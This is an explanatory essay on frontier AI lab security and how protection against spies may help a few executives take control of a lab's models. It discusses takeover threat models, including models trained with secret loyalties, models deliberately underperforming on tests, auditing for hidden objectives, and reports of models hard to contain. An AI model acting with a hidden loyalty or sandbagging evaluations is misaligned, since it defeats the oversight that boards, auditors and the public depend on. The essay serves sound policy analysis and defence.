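# Security against outsiders and the risk of insider capture at frontier AI labs

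## What is being protected, and from whom?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign intelligence services, competitors and criminals have reasons to steal from them, so the labs restrict who may enter certain rooms, read certain documents and run certain models. But if these restrictions leave few people who know what a lab's strongest models can do, and even fewer who control them, the people at the top may gain power that nobody else can check.

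### What a frontier lab holds

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused its first study of lab security on weights because they are the product of everything a lab spends on developing a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that spending but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fill, but might be able to work it out from the file.

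A lab that serves its model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and block them. It can't do this when someone runs stolen weights on private machines, as Anthropic pointed out in May 2025 when it tightened security around its Claude models. The lab also can't get the weights back. By RAND's count, at least one model that ranked among the best of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

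Labs also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. On that estimate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of a leading lab's techniques would gain about as much as by tripling its stock of chips.

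Stolen insights are useful to a thief in a different way from stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. A training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Insights also lose their value, some within weeks, when other researchers find the same trick or a better one.

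Unreleased models are weights too, but nobody outside the lab can run them. A thief who copies one obtains abilities that the public, and the people who would have to defend against misuse, have not yet seen. The same model gives insiders an advantage that outsiders cannot match and may not know about.

Labs also have to protect their computing power, the data centres full of specialised chips on which they train and run their models. Someone who steals a model's weights must still find chips to run it on, but the lab's own leaders already control both. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes a rough calculation of how many copies of an AI system a company could run. If AI systems become as efficient as the human brain in their use of computation, an AI company in 2030 could probably run millions or billions of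 copies, each working around the clock. That is a large assumption, but the leaders' advantage over a thief does not depend on the exact number.

### Why weights can stay put and insights cannot

A frontier model's weights are easier to protect because they take up terabytes. Most people who use the model in their work only need to send it questions and read the replies, so a lab can keep the weights on a few servers and give staff access through an interface that does not permit copying. In May 2025, Anthropic described two further controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and the other limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environment. At one megabyte per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and cut it off. Anthropic called its rate limits preliminary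 and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had already broken into its systems would still struggle to remove the weights unnoticed.

None of this works for an idea. RAND observed in 2024 that even a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many more people need to know it than need to handle the weights. Insights in general are kept in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides for management and the memories of the people who thought of them, often in several of these at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, which participants thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A long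 and intricate training pipeline is harder to steal because there is more of it. Labs can reduce the number of places where an insight is kept, but the researchers doubt that labs can isolate one completely.

Limits on outgoing network traffic do nothing about a microphone in a meeting room, a gap illustrated by a criminal case from the autumn of 2026. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) summarises the complaint, which says that a recorder was found on September 30 in an executive conference room at OpenAI, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he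 had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not give a motive. As of October 24, investigators were examining whether he had planned to share information with Saudi officials, but they had filed no espionage charge (EconoTimes, *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case*, 2026).

### Controlling people

If the secret is in people's heads, security measures have to apply to those people, and labs can borrow four methods that governments and companies have long used.

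*Need-to-know* is the rule that people receive only the information their task requires. A researcher who asks how a training recipe behaves with different data would get a summary of the answer without seeing the recipe.

A *compartment* is a body of information, often identified by a code word, that is open only to people on its access list. A spy who gets into one compartment should learn nothing about the others.

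A *clearance* is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see certain classified information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve clearances, or an equivalent check, for the strictest of their five levels of protection.

An *insider-risk programme* vets and monitors employees to detect those who may steal, leak or sabotage. In stronger programmes, a security team compares building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications, and investigates anything out of the ordinary.

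### Three people

The *outsider threat* is theft, spying or sabotage by people who do not lead the lab. It includes remote hackers and employees who secretly work for a foreign state or a rival. Such employees count as an outsider threat because someone outside the lab benefits, though security professionals usually call them an "insider threat". *Insider capture* means that a few people who legitimately lead or oversee a lab use its AI to gain power that others can no longer check. They may be executives, or government officials with authority over the lab.

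Three hypothetical employees illustrate the distinction. An engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service copies a new training method. A second engineer believes management is playing down test results that suggest an unreleased model behaves dangerously, and sends the results to an outside evaluator without permission. The chief executive decides that the strongest model is too sensitive for general use and limits access to a group of six.

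The spying engineer is a clear case of the outsider threat, but the engineer with the test results is harder to classify. The disclosure may expose some of the lab's methods, and the evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than the lab's. But it also informs someone whom the lab's leaders do not control about a dangerous model, and a lab at risk of capture badly needs such people.

The chief executive has stolen nothing and broken no rule. The decision may be well justified, because a careful company would keep most of its own staff from using a model that could help attackers break into computer systems. Capture begins only if the six start using the model to gain power beyond the reach of the board, the courts or the government. In scenarios Forethought published in April 2025, executives or officials demand exclusive access to the newest capabilities "on security or productivity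 grounds" and then use them for political strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. The scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything available at the time, but they are relevant to security policy because the first step, restricting access, would look like ordinary caution.

### What the rules catch

Standard definitions put the two engineers in the same class. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists both espionage and unauthorized disclosure as ways a person with authorized access can do damage. So does *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count any insider who passes insights to an unauthorized party as acting without authorization, whatever the motive. The practical reason is that when a monitoring system detects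 a restricted file going to an outside address, nobody can yet be sure what the sender intends, so the alarm is the same even though the penalties may later differ.

OpenAI has had a dispute of roughly this kind. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers, one of them Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a document on future safety and security measures and, as NDTV quoted him, "shared that with three external researchers for feedback". He maintains that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues shared documents this way all the time. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, by 2027–2028. He also said that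 OpenAI held a second document against him, a memo warning the board that the company's defences against foreign theft were far too weak. This is only his account, as OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Still, it shows how an employee worried about spies can end up accused of leaking.

Some security plans do let a worried engineer raise concerns. The benchmark by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes, from its second level up, a channel for staff to report security concerns, "including insider abuses", without fear of reprisal. This helps if the people who receive a report are independent of the people it concerns, a condition the benchmark does not state explicitly.

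Definitions of an insider that depend on authorization can miss a chief executive, who may be both the person using the access and the person granting it. One definition in NIST's *insider* entry covers a person who has authorized access but uses it "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) had a similar gap in its former definition, which depended on "unauthorised purposes". According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, NPSA switched in 2023 to a definition so broad that everyone with access counts as an insider. That includes the chief executive but doesn't distinguish them from anyone else with access.

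Martin and Mercer's own definition of an insider comes closer, since it covers anyone who betrays trust in potentially harmful ways. They also note that insiders may have authority over others. A chief executive who turned the company's models against its board would fit. Yet they too think the greatest potential for harm comes from insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, and personnel security has developed around that fear.

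Lab policy has followed the same pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy listed attackers that included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. A chief executive is technically an employee, but the list concerned attempts to steal weights, and someone who runs a model on the company's own servers doesn't need to steal it. Forethought, unusually, asks for the opposite emphasis and wants labs to build information security that is "robust against senior executives".

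Labs therefore aim most of their measures at the spying engineer. These measures also determine how many colleagues know that the strongest model exists, how many can test it, and whether anyone outside the group of six could find out what the six are doing with it. This raises the question of whether measures against the spy make the chief executive more dangerous.

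## How serious is the threat from outside?

Restrictions that might shield a chief executive from scrutiny are easier to justify if spying is a serious danger. Much of the public debate about that danger starts from RAND's 2024 study of how attackers could steal model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack.

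### Thirty-eight ways in

Many of the vectors are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords, tricking staff into revealing them or exploiting outdated software. Others have little to do with networks, including bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, planting a device on the premises, an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND found real-world uses of the vast majority of the vectors. Even organisations that had spent heavily on security have suffered severe breaches, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

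RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which run from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. The experts helped to score how feasible each attack vector was for each class, from 1 to 5. The scores assume an average technology company with only basic defences, and an attack counts as successful even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that a lab will probably lose its weights. The scores are more useful for comparing attackers. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states, so a lab that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

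Five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
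| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-risk programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

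In 2024 RAND considered SL5 then impossible to reach and thought labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is therefore least certain for the attackers that security advocates fear most. RAND offers it as a rough guide for security teams, not a pass-or-fail standard.

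### Fewer copies, fewer people

One of the two RAND recommendations that matter most for the balance of power inside a lab is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Protecting the main copy does little good if a researcher has left another on a poorly guarded machine, and a lab cannot control who uses its copies if it does not know where they are.

The other measure is to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. From SL3 upwards, a lab has to assume that an attacker may already be an employee, or may have taken over an employee's computer. Each authorised person is another target for bribery, blackmail or hacking. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

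RAND suggests easing the conflict with interfaces that prevent copying, so that more staff can work with the model at less risk. Protecting the weights therefore requires limiting the ability to copy the file to a few people, but it does not by itself require limiting who can use the model or know what it can do. A lab that also restricts use and knowledge of the model to a few people needs another reason, such as protecting its algorithmic insights or preventing misuse of a dangerous model.

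### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish a rating on RAND's scale. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her personal judgement, and she has a stake in the subject because she co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of SL5 within three years.

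A lab reaches a security level only when it has every measure on that level's list, because a thief will look for whatever is missing. The controls that Anthropic announced in the same month, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, resemble items from SL3 and SL4, but they aren't enough on their own to show that it has reached either level.

More recent evidence suggests that the upper levels remain unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights while it is running, ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights ranked eighth. Both technologies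 were still listed as work to be done two years after RAND had made confidential computing part of SL4 and recommended developing devices like the hardware module for SL5.

Methods for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh, which suggests that outsiders still lack an established way to check a lab's claims. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to labs and could profit if labs follow the advice. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

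The most specific recent account, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models.

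Both accounts could be true, because a lab may guard its weights well and still leave many useful techniques where a single dishonest employee could read them. RAND's five levels would not fully capture that weakness because they deal with weights, and RAND added a matching scale for insights only in 2026.

### Three cases

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, but did not include a model's weights. Google discovered the copying about a year and a half after it began. Thiergart pointed out that the theft happened at a company widely seen as a leader in security.

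The case of the recorder at OpenAI is much less settled. According to the Department of Justice, the engineer had joined in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in the executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the recorder on about September 28, two days before staff found it, and that its contents were encrypted. The complaint also alleges that on October 5 the engineer entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag that day (reported in Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*).

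Prosecutors have since alleged in a court filing that investigators found dozens of recordings, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts that the engineer had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

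The case has not reached trial. The former OpenAI engineer is still charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. On November 24 a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

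His lawyer told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They then asked the court to revoke his release because he might flee, and a hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The law presumes him innocent. If the allegations are true, one employee recorded many confidential meetings before the company noticed, but it would still be unclear whether any recording reached a foreign government.

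In a filing with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so a warning about what could happen is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, but Anthropic does not say in it who sent the applicants or whether it hired any of them.

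### Theft that nobody notices

None of these cases shows a foreign state taking a frontier model's weights. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted do not show this either, because both companies had already shared the models with selected outsiders, and a recipient apparently leaked each one.

Security advocates reply that the public record is a poor guide because the best spies are the least likely to appear in it. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. This is a reasonable argument against being reassured by a lack of reported attacks, but outsiders cannot check it, and it would sound just as convincing if states had stolen nothing from the labs.

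Public evidence shows that states can break into well-defended organisations and that employees can take secrets from leading AI companies, and labs' own staff have described weak internal controls. It is reasonable to infer that a capable state would have a good chance of success if it made a frontier lab its top priority. The case for heavy security rests on this inference. It is unknown how often states have already succeeded, and an estimate of the damage so far would be little more than a guess.

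Most of RAND's analysis also assumes a foreign state working in secret. Protecting a lab's weights from a government that uses its powers within its own borders would be significantly harder.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for urgency comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Large numbers of them would then speed up research so much that a lead of a few months could become decisive. A lab's lead consists largely of its algorithmic insights and, later, of the weights of those automated researchers. Aschenbrenner thought that labs protected both so badly that China could steal them, and that the United States would then lose its lead and any room to slow down for safety. He therefore wanted labs to secure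 their insights immediately, years before the most dangerous models existed.

He also predicted that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the known cases do not settle whether he was right. The Google engineer's copying took place before the essay appeared, and nobody has shown that the OpenAI recordings were passed on. A prediction about secret theft is very hard to test, which should lower confidence in it but does not show that it is false.

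Stolen insights are most useful to a rival that has the chips, data and engineers to use them before they go out of date. That rival is also the most likely to catch up without stealing anything.

Thiergart argued in her talk that if China draws level, the reason for security changes from theft to sabotage. When AI systems do most AI research, each side has more reason to corrupt the other's training data or models, and a lab that loses even a few weeks might never recover. She admitted that nobody knows how long the critical period would be. Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, hers still holds if the United States loses its lead, but it calls for somewhat different defences. Keeping a method secret does not prevent someone from tampering with the data, and RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights.

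The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument, from a protected lead to a safer outcome, depends on the people who hold the lead. They could use the extra months to test their models more carefully or to move even further ahead. Better security does not affect that choice, so the argument holds only if those leaders would choose caution.

### The cost in speed

Many researchers object that strict security slows down the work that makes a lab a target. RAND accepts that SL4 requires sacrificing far more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Thiergart wants SL5 but thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would burden AI companies too much. She said that government clearances take too long and that labs depend heavily on technical staff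 who are not US citizens.

Some former and current employees say OpenAI chose speed over security. According to AsiaOne's sources, staff began raising security concerns with top leaders and the board before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries.

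OpenAI responded that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. A spokesperson said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This supports OpenAI's claim that it now takes the problem seriously, and also suggests that much still needed fixing.

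A lab might underinvest in security even if the protection is worth the slowdown. If a lab were twelve months ahead of a foreign rival and strict security slowed its research by a tenth, its lead would shrink by 1.2 months over a year. If a successful theft without that security would cut the lead by nine months, to three, then measures that always worked would preserve more of the lead on average whenever the chance of such a theft that year was above about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real measures would not always work. But even if security were worthwhile against the foreign rival, the lab would be certain to lose 1.2 months against a domestic competitor that carried on at full speed.

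DePue's remark makes sense because a company bears the losses from its own delay, while much of the benefit of keeping a model from a hostile state goes to everyone else. Thiergart suggested that governments reward labs that reach SL4 or SL5, perhaps with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that no company could justify commercially.

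RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-maintained security systems, which let a lab see and control what happens on its network. They disagreed most sharply about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

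## How could security against outsiders help insiders take control?

Critics of heavy security mostly accept that spies are a danger. What worries them is what a lab's leaders could do behind the defences. The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought in April 2025. Combined with the work of other critics, it gives an argument with four premises:

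1. Security measures reduce the number of people who can use a lab's strongest models.
2. The lab's leaders decide who those people are.
3. Everyone else loses the knowledge and evidence they would need to object.
4. Sufficiently capable AI lets the remaining few act without many human helpers.

If all four are true, defending a lab against spies also makes insider capture easier. Nobody has to plan a takeover from the start. Forethought thinks the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants only moderate power, or who believes catastrophe will follow if they don't act.

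### Fewer people with access

One objection is that a lab could let its whole staff query the model through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends.

Researchers, however, often need to do more than ask questions. *Implications of the AI security gap* is an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It points out that most safety research consists of experiments on the most powerful model available. Researchers retrain the model, look for holes in its safeguards and study its internal workings, and the data they take away may reveal something about the weights. The author therefore thinks a lab cannot allow wide access of this kind "without massively increasing the security risk". Teams would also see fewer of each other's results. The essay is useful evidence of these drawbacks because its author strongly favours security and calls them "a minimal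 price to pay".

Fear of misuse can also reduce access. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Hours later Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Officials feared that hackers would use such models against critical networks. OpenAI called its restriction temporary and said the process should not become the long-term default. Both restrictions applied to customers, so they are only weak evidence about access inside the labs.

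Forethought expects access to narrow there as well. In 2025 many employees could use versions of their lab's models with few safety guardrails. Forethought predicts that labs will consider models with superhuman skill at hacking or weapons design too dangerous for most staff to use. It also predicts that AI will replace many human researchers, who will then have no reason to use the models. This second change has nothing to do with security, so a lab with poor defences could end up with just as few people with access.

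### Who writes the list

A strict access list could also restrain a chief executive, who seldom needs to handle weights or models without safeguards. When a lab first uses powerful AI hacking tools to strengthen its own defences, Forethought recommends withholding them from executives and from the staff who carry out the last stage of training, because both groups are well placed to tamper with future models.

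Whether a list works this way depends on who can overrule the people who keep it. Forethought warns that chief executives might exempt themselves, demanding unmonitored access on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. Heads of state could make the same demand in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse either. In Filan's August 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice.

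This is a forecast based on how much authority executives have, and Forethought does not cite a case of an AI executive making such a demand. A lab's leaders also do not always choose who can use its models. Under the restrictions of June 2026, the administration decided which customers could use OpenAI's model. That moved the decision to officials but did not give it to many more people.

### What everyone else can still prove

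Large secrets are hard to keep in a company whose staff have friends, families and job offers from competitors. Davidson himself told Filan that if a lab asked its employees not to mention that it was carrying out a coup, the request would backfire.

But leaders would not have to tell their employees what they were doing with a model, and employees can't object effectively unless they know that the model exists, what it can do, and who is using it for what. Forethought noted in 2025 that nothing required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally, although some had promised to share such information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had made a similar complaint in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), arguing that labs which develop models in secret impose risks on the public "without the public's knowledge or consent".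 It objected to labs hiding the risk, but it also wanted them to take security as seriously as researchers who handle dangerous pathogens do.

A rumour is also much weaker than evidence, especially against what Forethought calls a *secret loyalty*. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or the public while working for one person or a small group. If a chief executive gave one to the AI systems that do a lab's research, those systems could pass it on to the models they build, some of which might eventually run government offices or weapons. Such a model could also deliberately do badly in tests to hide its capabilities.

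Auditors may need a model's training data to find a secret loyalty, but that is the material a secure lab is most reluctant to share. Forethought cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. A lab can have sound security reasons for refusing auditors that data, so outsiders could not tell from the refusal alone whether its leaders had something to hide.

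In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He writes, "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." A lab that keeps its tests within a small group loses some of that correction, even if everyone in the group is honest.

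### Acting without helpers

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. An executive who wants to misuse a lab's models today needs engineers to do the work, and any of them can refuse or go to a journalist. If AI systems do the engineering, that check disappears.

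This is the most speculative part of the argument, and Davidson himself described serious obstacles for a company that tried to take over a country. Its general-purpose model would probably not control weapons directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems that all secretly obeyed the company, and get the designs past reviewers already looking for Chinese sabotage. Years later, someone might run a new test on an old copy of the model and expose the scheme.

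Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested another obstacle. An executive who builds an AI that hides its real loyalty has reason to fear that it is deceiving the executive too. Davidson doubted that this would stop someone who already trusted the model enough to release it, but agreed that executives who worried about losing control of their AI would hesitate. The worry is now practical, since some models may be too hard to control to rely on in a takeover. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that people familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models said some were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

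Insider capture can also fall short of a coup. A small group could use a powerful model to outmanoeuvre the lab's board, influence regulators or find out which employees are talking to reporters. This would require a less capable AI and no control over weapons. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, including one led by a president, at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". Nobody has estimated how much of that risk comes from security measures.

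### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, takes the argument further in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed, and predicted that the first lab to build AGI would wait longer because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and a forced shutdown. He expected them to use the system to build stronger ones in the meantime.

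A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group will most likely conclude, wrongly, that its AI is safe. If the AI really is safe, the same few people will have unprecedented power. They might use it for ordinary ends, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial over their earlier recklessness.

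He also explains how security could disable whistleblowing as a check on insiders. A president who learns about a secret project from a whistleblower may shut it down. So even project leaders with bad intentions have a reason to tell the president early and ask for help keeping the technology out of Chinese hands. When a whistleblower comes forward later, the president's first thought will be that this person is a traitor.

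Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race to build AGI, and that the best protection was for well-meaning people to win it. He now thinks that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, that China will find out through spying, and that even well-meaning winners will be tempted to abuse their position. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, saying that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

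He wants labs to keep their weights private but publish what their best internal models can do, along with a written argument that those models do not endanger the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models through an interface, and employees could publicly criticise the safety argument without permission. He concedes that hostile groups would learn some things sooner and that the same few people would still make the decisions. He is less sure of these proposals than of the problem.

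The claim that China will find out anyway is the weakest step, because it assumes that security fails. The better a lab's defences become, the more a foreign rival would learn from its announcements. American competitors, which have no national spy agency working for them, might learn a good deal even now. Kokotajlo answers that a list of capabilities and a safety argument would do little to help anyone build the model. That is plausible for test scores, but less so for a detailed safety argument that explains how the lab trained its system.

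### Security that gets in a leader's way

None of this leads Forethought to recommend weaker security. Its researchers want strong protection partly because an executive who wishes to create a secret loyalty has to tamper with something. The executive must change the training data, the code or the finished weights, and then get the altered model through the lab's tests. Good security can obstruct each of these steps:

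- Different teams control different stages of training, so that nobody can influence all of them.
- Several people review all the code used to build a model.
- Immediately after training, the lab computes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and stores it in several safe places.
- Anyone who wants to use a model without guardrails must go through an interface that records their activity, or get permission from several people.

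Compartments can also help prevent insider capture. Davidson told Filan that the people who train a model should not be able to read the code for tests that look for hidden goals, since they could otherwise teach the model to pass. The same controls protect the lab against a disgruntled employee or a foreign agent, so a lab does not always have to choose between stopping spies and restraining its leaders.

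Each control has gaps. Two code reviewers may conspire. A fingerprint reveals changes made after training, but not a loyalty that someone trained into the model from the start. Technical staff also constantly retrain models for ordinary research, and they could remove the guardrails each time. Forethought admits it has no full solution to this.

The biggest gap is that a control does not really constrain a chief executive who can order an exception to it. Forethought considers senior executives the most significant threat because they may have, or demand, permissions that nobody else has.

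### Would leaks spread the power?

If secrecy concentrates power, model theft might distribute it. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan writes that if nobody could steal a trained model, the first company or country to build AGI "could essentially dominate everyone else". He adds that each improvement in security makes investing and racing more attractive, since fewer rivals can steal the resulting model. Forethought also lists model theft among the reasons the number of frontier developers might grow.

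It matters a great deal who would receive stolen files or models. Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January, was involved with technology companies in China when he copied the files. *Implications of the AI security gap* suggests that the most capable state hackers would keep a stolen model to themselves, or at most share it with allies, because they would not want terrorists to have it either. The theft would then give the model to a second small group, inside a foreign government, that is even less accountable to the public than the first.

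A foreign copy of a model's weights might stop a lab's leaders from dominating other countries. It would do little to help the lab's board, a court or a member of Congress, who need to know what the leaders are doing with the weights rather than have a copy themselves. News of a theft could even make insider capture at home more likely, because it would strengthen the case for giving fewer people access to the weights or for merging the labs into a single government project.

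The leaks that help overseers are leaks of facts. When employees tell a journalist that their company is ignoring a danger, the public learns about the danger and no foreign state gets a model. Standard definitions of an insider threat treat leaks of facts and leaks of models alike. A security programme that does the same loses a useful check on the leadership and adds little protection.

Filan suggested that job changes and corporate espionage might keep American labs roughly level with each other. Davidson agreed that this could help, but thought two independent labs would provide most of the benefit. Even without espionage, their models could audit each other for secret loyalties, and the army could give one company's AI control of a robot and the other's the power to switch it off.

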